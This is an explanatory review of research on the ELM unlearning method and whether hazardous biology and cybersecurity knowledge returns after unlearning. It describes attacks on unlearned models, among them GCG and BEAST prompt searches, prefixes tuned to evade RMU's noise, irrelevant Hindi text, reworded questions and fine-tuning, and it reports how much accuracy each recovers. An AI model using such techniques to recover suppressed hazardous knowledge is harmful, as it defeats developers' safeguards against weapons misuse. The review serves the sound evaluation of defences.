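# Does hazardous knowledge return after a language model is trained to predict like a novice?

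## What would count as erased knowledge coming back?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked whether a company could remove one person's data from a trained model without training a new one. The aim has widened with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn to predict what comes next in enormous collections of text, and they pick up whole fields of knowledge as they do. Some developers want to remove some of this knowledge, especially what would help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

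*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the main method of self-conditioned unlearning. ELM trains a model towards the predictions the same model makes when told that the writer is a novice rather than an expert. The trained model scores close to chance on the usual tests. Those scores don't settle whether the knowledge can return, and the answer depends on what counts as a return.

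### Why refusal is not enough

Developers usually guard against misuse by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, more specific set of texts) until it refuses dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) can still reach it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. They also considered leaving hazardous texts out of the original training data, but objected that an attacker can put the same material back by fine-tuning.

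Their case is strongest for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Customers use it through an interface, and some providers also let them fine-tune it. The provider can always run unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone. But if the developer publishes the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, anyone who downloads them can train the model again, and the developer can't run unlearning on that copy afterward. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address relearning in open models.

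Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise two doubts about whether removal is a good idea. First, much knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, so defenders lose it along with attackers. Second, a model may rebuild a hazardous capability by combining harmless facts that it has kept. Li and colleagues proposed dealing with the first problem by serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. That works only while the developer controls access, and it does not address the second problem.

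### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that are both called "unlearning". Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model's weights, while suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs. Removal is difficult because training spreads a fact over many weights, and the same weights serve many other facts. The dependable way to remove a document's influence is to drop it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which researchers call the gold standard. This is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

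Even the gold standard may not remove hazardous knowledge. A developer can drop a particular paper on viruses from the training data, but not the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule, because the model may have assembled it from many texts that are each harmless alone. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data guarantees nothing about outputs, and that suppressing outputs will always be imperfect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, similarly reports that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, so many methods instead suppress knowledge by intervening on the prompt, the model's internal states or its output probabilities.

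Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, place representation-level attenuation between behavioural suppression and true forgetting. Under behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the content in response to ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in the weights. Under representation-level attenuation, the traces inside the network have also weakened, but an attacker may still recover some of them. True forgetting means that the model's behaviour and internals match those of a model trained without the unwanted texts. The researchers regard true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

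Forgetting is hard to test directly because nobody has a model retrained without the hazardous data to compare with. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a criterion that an experimenter can apply. It counts unlearning as failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy on hazardous questions, either without changing the weights or by training on texts that carry little or no information about the hazardous subject. The texts are restricted because a model that answers virology questions after training on a virology textbook may have learned the answers from the textbook. If it can answer them after training on unrelated encyclopedia articles instead, it cannot have learned the virology from those articles.

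The criterion is rightly asymmetric, because one successful attack shows that unlearning failed, while even many unsuccessful attacks can't rule out a better one.

### The questions and the texts

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions built by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to build. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so WMDP instead covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. A model that guesses scores 25%. How well a multiple-choice score tracks real hazard is disputed.

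Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. They were less sure that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to the model's general ability.

Researchers score the model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counting the most probable letter as its choice. The model doesn't have to write out an answer, so one that would refuse in conversation still gets a score. Łucki and colleagues chose this procedure because it can detect knowledge that a refusal would hide.

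The questions come with two sets of texts. The forget set contains the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should behave as before. For biology, Li and colleagues took the forget set from the scientific papers behind the questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their method does not train on the questions, so a lower score means that unlearning has spread from the texts to questions outside the training data. They also gathered harmless biology and computing texts as a retain set, but their method worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles that has little in common with the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still pairs WMDP's forget texts with Wikitext.

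A method that wrecked the model would also bring its WMDP score down to 25%. Researchers therefore also test general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, though the average score can hide large losses in particular subjects. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, RMU, to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and the computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. So RMU had also erased introductory material that nobody meant to remove.

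### The methods under attack

The unlearning methods in these studies are forms of fine-tuning. Some adjust the model's weights directly. Others, including ELM, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains an update to add to it. This update is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 update has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the total. LoRA is just as convenient for an attacker who wants to undo unlearning.

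Three methods recur as comparisons with ELM:

- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text (the numbers it computes inside its layers while reading) towards a random vector, and holds its activations on the retain set near their original values.
- Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of answers from the forget set, relative to the probability that the original model gave them.
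- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other, in this case a refusal over the correct answer to a hazardous question.

Łucki and colleagues included DPO, an ordinary form of safety training, for comparison. If attacks recover hazardous knowledge from an unlearned model as easily as from one that has only learned to refuse, unlearning adds little protection.

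### What an attacker can touch

An attacker with access only to prompts can type text and read the reply, like an ordinary customer of a closed model. An attacker with access to activations runs the model on their own machine and can read or alter the numbers inside its layers as it runs, without changing the weights. An attacker with access to the weights can also delete some of them or train the model further, which produces a different model.

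These categories overlap a little in practice. Some of the strongest prompt attacks come from an automated search that uses gradients, which are calculated through the model's weights, to decide which words to try next. Anybody could type in the resulting prompt, but finding it requires access to the weights.

Access to activations and weights matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads the files has both. The developer cannot watch for suspicious requests or recall the copies. The same is true of a closed model if its weights are stolen, and a service that lets customers fine-tune a model gives them part of this access.

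In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call attacks on activations and weights "model tampering" and give another reason to run them, which also applies to closed models. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour they find by searching through prompts is therefore a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues want evaluators to stress models in a similar way. They note that Meta's reported safety testing before it released the open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

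### The recovered fraction

Accuracy after an attack means little by itself, because models start from different scores and unlearning lowers them by different amounts. The recovered fraction puts the results on a common scale:

Recovered fraction = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Łucki and colleagues, for example, tested RMU on Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions and the unlearned model scored 29.9%, a loss of 34.5 percentage points. After they fine-tuned the unlearned model on five texts from the forget set, it scored 62.4%, a gain of 32.5 points. The attack therefore recovered 94% of the loss (32.5/34.5).

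A value of 0% means the attack recovered no accuracy, and 100% means the model is back at its original score. The value exceeds 100% if the attack raises the model above that score. The fraction doesn't show where the recovered accuracy came from, so readers also need to consider which texts, if any, the attacker trained the model on.

Small differences between scores mean little. With 1,273 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. Published scores for the same model and method differ by about as much. For RMU on Zephyr-7B in biology, Li and colleagues report 31.2%, Gandikota and colleagues 30.5%, and Łucki and colleagues 29.9%. A two-point error in the score after the attack would change the 94% figure by about six points.

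The recovered fraction is even less reliable for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score only from 44.0% to 28.2%, so the same two-point error would shift the recovered fraction by nearly 13 points. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first because their cybersecurity results were more volatile.

### Two comparative studies

Most of the comparable evidence on attacks comes from two studies, only one of which includes ELM. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods, including ELM and RMU, to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. For each method, they saved eight copies of the model, called checkpoints, at evenly spaced points during the unlearning. They added one model that other researchers had already published, which made 65 checkpoints, and ran 11 attacks on them.

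The best checkpoint of each method was the one with the highest unlearning score. This score is the fall in WMDP biology accuracy minus the fall in general ability, all divided by the gap between the original model's biology accuracy and guessing. General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval (a quarter each), and a conversation test, MT-Bench (half). The original model scores 0, and a perfect method, which reduces biology accuracy to guessing without harming general ability, scores 1.

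Che and colleagues also required their attacks to be universal, meaning that one adversarial prompt or one change to the activations had to work across many questions. Such an attack has to draw out knowledge, because it can't succeed just by forcing the letter B, as a prompt tailored to one question might. They set aside 64 biology questions for developing the attacks that involve no training. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, added an attack of their own and kept its details from the other authors.

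The study's main limitation is that every checkpoint derives from the same base model. But Rohit Gandikota, who was first author on the ELM paper, is a co-author of the study, so a careless reimplementation of ELM is unlikely to explain the results.

Łucki and colleagues used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves, on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from WMDP's documents. They assumed an attacker with white-box access, who can see and change everything inside the model. The attacker may also have a copy of the model from before unlearning, which makes several of the attacks stronger. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 5 to 1,000 examples, and drew it from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia to see whether its subject made a difference.

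| What the attack touches | Che and colleagues | Łucki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Four automated prompt searches; one handwritten prompt | An automated search for a prefix, adapted to unlearned models |
| Activations | Small changes to the encoded prompt, or to a hidden layer | Reading answers from each layer; orthogonalization, which removes one direction from a layer's activations |
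| Weights | Pruning (deleting selected weights); LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text; LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers; fine-tuning of all weights on biology papers | Pruning; LoRA fine-tuning on forget, retain or Wikipedia text |
| ELM tested? | Yes | No |

The last row limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the second study. RMU disrupts activations, while ELM trains on next-word probabilities, so an attack that works by undoing RMU's disruption may not work on an ELM model, which may have no similar disruption to undo. The attack might also work just as well on ELM, but it would have to be tested there to find out.

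## How does training towards a novice's predictions suppress knowledge?

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so an opening sentence can change all its later predictions. If a passage about viruses opens by introducing its writer as an expert in bioweapons, the model will give more probability to precise technical terms than if the sentence had introduced a novice. ELM uses the difference between these two sets of predictions as its training signal. The original model supplies both sets, so nobody has to write out what an ignorant model should say or find a second model that lacks the knowledge. In the abstract of the conference version, Gandikota and colleagues describe this as using the model's ability to evaluate its own knowledge.

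### From a description of the writer to a training target

A language model normally gives the probability of a passage x after a description of its writer, written P(x | novice) or P(x | expert). Gandikota and colleagues instead use the model to estimate the probability of the description given the passage, P(novice | x) or P(expert | x). The model then acts as a classifier that sorts novice writing from expert writing, with the description as the class label, like "spam" for an email.

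ELM's target makes a passage more probable if it looks like a novice's work and less probable if it looks like an expert's:

P\*(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(novice | x) / P(expert | x)]^η

P(x) is the original model's probability for the passage with no description before it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we still have to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent η (eta) sets the strength of the change. At η = 0, the bracketed term becomes 1 and the target is the original model.

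A language model doesn't output P(novice | x), but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that are easier to get:

P(novice | x) = P(x | novice) × P(novice) / P(x)

The same rule holds for the expert. Dividing the novice's version by the expert's cancels P(x). It also leaves a factor of P(novice) / P(expert), but that factor is the same for every passage, so it drops out when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. What remains is

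P\*(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

The original model can compute all three probabilities on the right by reading the same passage once with no description, once with the novice description and once with the expert description. In training, ELM applies the formula to one next word (strictly, one token) at a time. Because this rescales the probabilities at every word instead of once for the whole passage, the word-by-word target only approximates the formula above.

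The formula comes from image generation. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2022 to make image generators follow descriptions more closely, and Gandikota used a related technique in 2023 to stop an image generator from producing chosen concepts.

### A worked example

Suppose a hazardous passage breaks off and only three words could come next: the correct technical term, a vague word and an off-topic word. The probabilities below are invented.

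| | Correct term | Vague word | Off-topic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no description | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With the novice description | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| With the expert description | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Novice ÷ expert | 0.25 | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| Target, η = 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Target, η = 2 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Target, η = 10 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With η = 1, the correct term gets 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, the vague word 0.30 × 3.33 = 1.00 and the off-topic word 0.10 × 6 = 0.60. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.57 and 0.34.

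Even at η = 1, the correct term is less probable under the target (0.09) than under the novice description (0.20), so "training towards a novice's predictions" only roughly describes ELM. At η = 1, the target equals the novice's distribution only if the original model, with no description, predicts exactly as it does when playing the expert, because P(x) and P(x | expert) then cancel and leave P(x | novice). They don't cancel in the example, where the expert description raises the correct term from 0.60 to 0.80. No other value of η gives exactly the novice's numbers in this example, but the closest is around 0.65, which gives a target of about 0.20, 0.54 and 0.26.

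A larger η pushes the target well beyond the novice's predictions. The probability of the correct term soon drops to nearly zero, and then the probability of the vague word starts to fall too, because the off-topic word has the highest ratio of novice to expert probability. With a large enough η, the target gives the vague word almost no probability, even though a real novice would often write it.

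Gandikota and colleagues report η = 500 for their main configuration, and their equations use η as an exponent. Taken literally, that would make the off-topic word in the example more than 10^127 times as probable as the vague one. If one word's novice-to-expert ratio were only 2% higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's would still rise by a factor of about 20,000. The target would put practically all its probability on the word with the highest ratio, which could easily be a rare word that makes no sense in the sentence. ELM also uses this kind of target to generate some of its own training text, and it's hard to see how text generated with such an extreme setting could be readable. The training code therefore probably reduces the effect of η somewhere, at least when it generates text, but the equations don't show where. The researchers do report that lower values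 of η weakened the erasure and did less harm to general ability.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. ELM adds up three of them, each with its own weight.

**The erase loss** compares the model in training with the target on passages from the forget set. It uses cross-entropy, which for each position in the text is

−Σ target(w) × log Q(w)

where Q(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the word w, and the sum runs over every possible next word. The loss is smallest when Q equals the target. In the example with η = 1, the original model has a loss of about 1.52 (using natural logarithms), and a model that matched the target perfectly would have a loss of about 0.90. The model in training reads the passage with no description in front, so it has to learn to make the altered predictions unprompted. The target always comes from the original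 model, which stays fixed.

**The retain loss** has the same form, but its passages come from the retain set and its target is the original model's prediction. It penalises the model for changing its behaviour on ordinary text.

**The fluency loss** trains the model to write sensibly when someone asks about the erased subject. With only the first two losses, the model learns to avoid the expert's words but not what to write in their place. To build training examples, ELM prompts the original model with a hazardous passage, followed by a stock remark that the topic is harmful and a suggestion of a more cheerful one. The original model continues the text, choosing its words from the altered distribution, and the model in training learns to reproduce that continuation. The loss excludes the words of the hazardous prompt, because including them would teach the model to write them.

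Gandikota and colleagues say on their project page that the finished model should act as if it had never heard of the concept. ELM's stock remark that the subject is harmful works against that aim, because a model that had never heard of the subject would have no reason to call it harmful. The researchers chose to have ELM acknowledge the subject and move on, and they note that a developer can change this with a different prompt.

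### Settings

Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages from WMDP's forget set for biology, each at most 700 characters long, and 1,000 for cybersecurity. The expert description began "You are an expert in" and continued with keywords for the subject. The novice description is more flexible, because a developer can contrast the bioweapons expert with either a bioweapons novice or an expert in ordinary biology.

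Zephyr-7B processes text through 32 layers. The researchers trained rank-4 LoRA updates on layers 4 to 7 only. In their tests, early layers gave better erasure than late ones, and a higher rank brought no clear benefit. The adapter (the file that holds the LoRA update) in Bau Lab's published *elm-zephyr-7b-beta* is 5.25 MB, the size of a rank-4 update to every weight matrix in four layers, stored at four bytes per number. It holds about 1.3 million trained numbers, or roughly 0.02% of the size of the model.

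Not every ELM model uses these settings. The adapter in Bau Lab's *elm-Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* takes up 336 MB, 64 times as much. A rank-4 update to all 32 layers of that model would take up only about 42 MB in the same format, so this adapter must have a higher rank.

The score on hazardous questions dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly. Biology scores took longer to fall than cybersecurity scores, possibly because the model knew more biology to begin with.

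### Scores before any attack

The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after ELM. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |

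Gandikota and colleagues call these scores near-random, which is fair for cybersecurity but slightly understates the biology result. On biology, Llama-3-8B-Instruct ends up 7.2 points above guessing, more than five times the standard error for a set of 1,273 questions, so chance can't explain the gap. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the gap is surviving knowledge and how much comes from cues in the wording of the options, which may help a model with no knowledge of the subject.

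Another set of ELM weights scores lower on biology but loses more general ability. *LLM GAT*, the collection of models that accompanies Che and colleagues' study of tampering attacks, includes an ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this version, the biology score falls from 70% to 24%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the MMLU score, which measures general ability, falls from 64% to 59%. The MMLU drop is about five points, compared with the two points that the ELM paper reports for the same base model.

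A training target that overshoots the novice's predictions might also have pushed scores well below 25%, the score expected from guessing, by teaching the model to avoid correct answers. Anyone could then infer the correct answers from what the model avoided. None of these averages is well below 25%.

ELM lowers the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it hurts harmless subjects close to the erased one about as much as RMU does, which Gandikota and colleagues list among the method's limitations. On Zephyr-7B, the two methods also leave the model with nearly the same biology score. They differ more clearly in what the models write when someone asks about the erased subject. The researchers measured this difference by having a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, compute the perplexity of each answer. A perplexity of 10 means that Llama gave the words in the answer a typical probability of one in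 ten, so lower values usually indicate more natural text. The original Zephyr's answers scored 6.0, compared with 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU.

Besides hazardous science, they tried removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B Chat, using 3,000 passages from the books. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the series fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above guessing. A method that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had designed for this subject left the score at 58.6%.

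### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues ran six ablations on Zephyr-7B, removing or replacing one part of the method each time to see what that part did.

| Version of ELM | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
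| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random Wikipedia text in the fluency loss | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Both replacements | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

Without the retain loss, the model guesses on all questions, not just hazardous ones. Removing the fluency loss makes erasure slightly stronger but turns the model's answers into gibberish.

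The random target is the best evidence that the comparison between novice and expert matters. In biology, training towards random numbers leaves the score at 57.9%, only 6.5 points below the original. If ELM worked by scrambling the model's predictions on hazardous text, random numbers should lower the score as much as ELM's own target does. In cybersecurity, the random target works nearly as well as ELM's, bringing the score down to 28.7%. Zephyr-7B knew less about cybersecurity to start with, and almost any disturbance may have been enough to suppress that knowledge. Claims about ELM's particular mechanism therefore rest mainly on the biology results.

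The version of ELM without an erase loss still has the fluency loss, so the model is trained to change the subject whenever hazardous material comes up. Yet it scores 64.8% on biology, the same as the original model within the margin of error. As with refusal training, a model can learn to write harmless replies to hazardous prompts without losing any knowledge that a multiple-choice test can detect.

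The perplexity column can mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. The version with both replacements has a lower perplexity than full ELM, but its sample answer is one meaningless word repeated with numbers in between. Applying ELM to Llama-3-8B also cut the perplexity of its answers from 9.1 to 4.5, though unlearning is unlikely to have improved the model's writing.

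### What the objective leaves open

The original model uses the same weights to predict like a novice or like an expert, depending on the sentence placed before the text. It still has the expert's knowledge when it predicts like a novice, so a low probability for the correct term doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is missing.

Training could therefore succeed without erasing any knowledge. The LoRA update might reproduce the novice description's effect inside the network and apply it whenever hazardous material appears. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, in order to make it better behaved, and Gandikota and colleagues cite that work as related to their own. ELM's target is more extreme than the predictions that the novice description alone produces, so the update would also have to exaggerate the description's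 effect, but that doesn't require erasing knowledge either.

Training could also have damaged the weights that hold the facts. Either outcome can give the same erase loss, because the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities on the training passages. If a single switch lowers the loss as much as thousands of separate changes to stored facts would, training may well produce the switch first.

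Some of ELM's answers read like role-play. When asked about an Epstein–Barr virus protein, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B began writing about computer viruses and what "the novice writer" might know. When asked about a piece of security software, it produced a rambling blog post whose narrator claimed to be "a total rubbish coder". Another sample, on vaccine development, included a remark that the subject sounded too dangerous, then switched to dogs. To produce that remark, the network must still recognise hazardous biology. These are a handful of samples, and recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it. Still, they look more like feigned ignorance than the output of a model that never saw the material.

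The contrast between novice and expert also mixes knowledge with style. Experts write in technical prose and novices write conversationally, and the formula rewards every difference between them, including tone. But if the model gives a word the same probability under the novice and expert descriptions, the ratio is 1 and the formula does not single that word out. ELM can therefore target only what the original model associates with expertise, which may not include harmless-looking facts that become hazardous in combination.

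The 5,000 biology passages contain at most 3.5 million characters, about as much as half a dozen long novels, and the losses don't directly constrain what the model does with any other text. Its behaviour elsewhere depends on how far the change generalises, and the evidence on this favours ELM. The training passages are scientific prose and the test is multiple-choice, yet test accuracy fell by more than half. The change must therefore affect some computation that the model uses both to read papers and to answer questions. If it had only altered the model's choice of words in long passages, it would probably have left the answers unchanged, as the fluency loss did.

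High loss on the forget set is nonetheless poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, published in June 2025, summarises eight months of small experiments with many unlearning methods. Almost all the methods produced a high loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored the accuracy almost at once. The report concludes that the capabilities were "merely hidden". It doesn't include a result for ELM, but ELM's erase loss also rewards a change in predictions.

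### The case for editing early layers

Gandikota and colleagues answer the worry about a switch by pointing to where they changed the network. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Studies by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) and Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) traced the recall of facts largely to MLPs in the early and middle layers. Gandikota and colleagues argue that low-rank updates in those layers eliminate the internal representation of the knowledge, whereas a change near the output might only hide it. As evidence, they cite their comparison of layers, in which early edits worked better, and probes that found little trace of the answers inside the ELM model.

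The edit is in layers 4 to 7, where it can prevent the network from computing the correct answer at all. This location rules out the crudest kind of suppression, a filter in the last layer that discards the correct answer after the network has computed it.

But preventing a model from recalling knowledge is different from deleting it. In Zephyr-7B, 28 of the 32 layers keep their original weights exactly, so any hazardous knowledge stored there remains, and ELM can at most block access to it. In the edited layers, a rank-4 update changes a weight matrix's output only when the input has a component along at least one of four directions, and for most of these matrices the input has 4,096 dimensions. So small a change seems unlikely to overwrite thousands of facts individually. More plausibly, it interferes with a route that many of them share. The ablation of rank is consistent with this, since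 a higher rank would presumably help if ELM had to overwrite each fact individually. The argument is weaker for the published Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, which has a much larger adapter.

Unlearning can fail when it edits different layers from the ones that hold the knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests in which researchers trained made-up facts (names paired with birthdays) into some of a model's layers, then tried to unlearn them by adjusting other layers with gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen text. The post reports that a fine-tuning attack still recovered the facts. Gradient ascent has a cruder target than ELM, and real biology knowledge didn't enter the model through a few chosen layers. Still, the result means that ELM's choice of layers protects against recovery only to the extent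 that the hazardous knowledge is in layers 4 to 7, or can't be reached by any path around them.

Gandikota and colleagues call it an open question whether ELM can erase complex subjects whose parts are closely connected to other knowledge. They also acknowledge that their tests may miss some of the ways erasure changes a model's behaviour.

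## Can prompts alone bring the knowledge back?

Every attacker can write prompts, so a defence that fails against prompts won't stop any of them. ELM withstood the two automated prompt searches that its designers tried. In Che and colleagues' study, the best of five prompt attacks recovered about 30% of the accuracy that ELM had removed. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before an English question recovered between 47% and 73%, depending on the model.

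### How a search for prompts works

A handwritten jailbreak usually gives the model some reason to comply, such as a role to play, but an automated search doesn't need one. It fixes a target, typically the opening words of a helpful answer, and looks for extra text that makes the model likely to write those words. Because the model gives a probability to every possible next token, the search can measure whether one string of nonsense makes the target slightly more likely than another does, long before the model complies.

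Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches an arbitrary string of tokens to the request and changes one token at a time. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token string allows about 640,000 single changes, too many to try one by one. GCG therefore uses a gradient to estimate how much each change would raise the probability of the target. The estimates are rough, so the search tests a batch of the most promising changes on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

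BEAST uses beam search and needs no gradients. It builds its string from left to right, drawing likely next tokens from the model's own predictions. After each token, it scores the unfinished strings, keeps the best few and extends those. In the study by Che and colleagues, a BEAST attack took 630 runs of the model, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600.

### The searches that ELM withstood

Gandikota and colleagues took questions from WMDP, left out the answer options and used GCG to search for a 20-token string to add after the question. Within 200 steps, the search found suffixes that made the original models write potentially harmful text. After more than 5,000 steps, it had found none that made an ELM model write about the erased subject. In the printed examples, the ELM model responded to a question about influenza with a profile of a Japanese band in one case and an advertisement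 for an essay-writing service in another.

Little published evidence supports the large contrast between 200 steps and 5,000. Gandikota and colleagues don't say how many questions they attacked or give a success rate. They print two GCG examples for ELM, both about influenza, and one BEAST example about a web browser. In the BEAST example, the original model gives only a vague guess under the same attack, so the example doesn't show that BEAST can extract this knowledge from a model that has it.

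The target in the influenza test was also a poor choice, because it only restated the request as the start of an answer. A model that had never read a virology paper could write it by copying the question. The failed search therefore mainly measures how strongly the ELM model tends to change the subject, which its fluency loss trains it to do, and is much weaker evidence of whether the facts survive.

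### Why a failed search is weak evidence

RMU had passed the same kind of test, with researchers reporting that standard GCG was ineffective against it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation. By pushing activations towards a random vector, RMU also makes the model's next-word probabilities partly random, so GCG's gradient carries little information about which change to the prompt would help. Dang and colleagues count this as robustness, but it only defeats attackers who rely on this gradient, and the model could still hold all the knowledge.

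Łucki and colleagues tested this by redesigning the search around RMU's weaknesses. Their main change was to put the added text before the question, where it can keep hazardous terms from triggering RMU's noise. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at each word depend only on that word and the words before it. A suffix therefore can't change how the model processes the question, and once a hazardous term triggers the noise, it persists through the rest of the text.

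As well as aiming for a few target words, they searched for prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original Zephyr-7B, with extra weight on the earliest tokens, where the noise begins. The prefixes were at least 100 tokens long. The researchers developed them on only six WMDP questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had got wrong, then measured accuracy on the whole biology set.

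| Method (Zephyr-7B) | Before attack | With best prefix | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

The standard search had failed on RMU, but RMU lost more of its effect than ordinary refusal training did. The earlier failures had come from the search, not from a lack of knowledge in the model.

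Łucki and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the wording of the questions. Breaking up words at regular intervals barely changed RMU's score. When they used the model's activations to choose which words to break up, RMU came within 2.2 points of the original model's score on the same altered questions. A small change in format can also cause a test to miss a weakness, since some of the adversarial strings they found worked only when the question was formatted as a chat. Scores differed by up to 20 points between the two formats.

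RMU models tend to write gibberish on hazardous subjects, and the prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not necessarily stop this. Other prefixes restored normal conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Noise is less likely to be an obstacle with ELM. Gandikota and colleagues measured the size of the activations on hazardous text and found that ELM's are abnormal in the early layers but return to normal by the middle of the network, while RMU's stay abnormal throughout. But the limitation of suffixes applies to any model that processes text from left to right, and the GCG test on ELM used a suffix.

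### One prompt for many questions

Che and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so their attacks didn't have to make the model write a particular sentence. They used five attacks. Three were GCG, BEAST and AutoPrompt, which, like GCG, searches using gradients. The fourth was a version of PAIR, in which another language model proposes a text and tries to improve it based on how accurate the answers were. The fifth was a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. Each attack used the same text for all questions. BEAST's text went between the question and its options so that the search could not pick up hints from the options.

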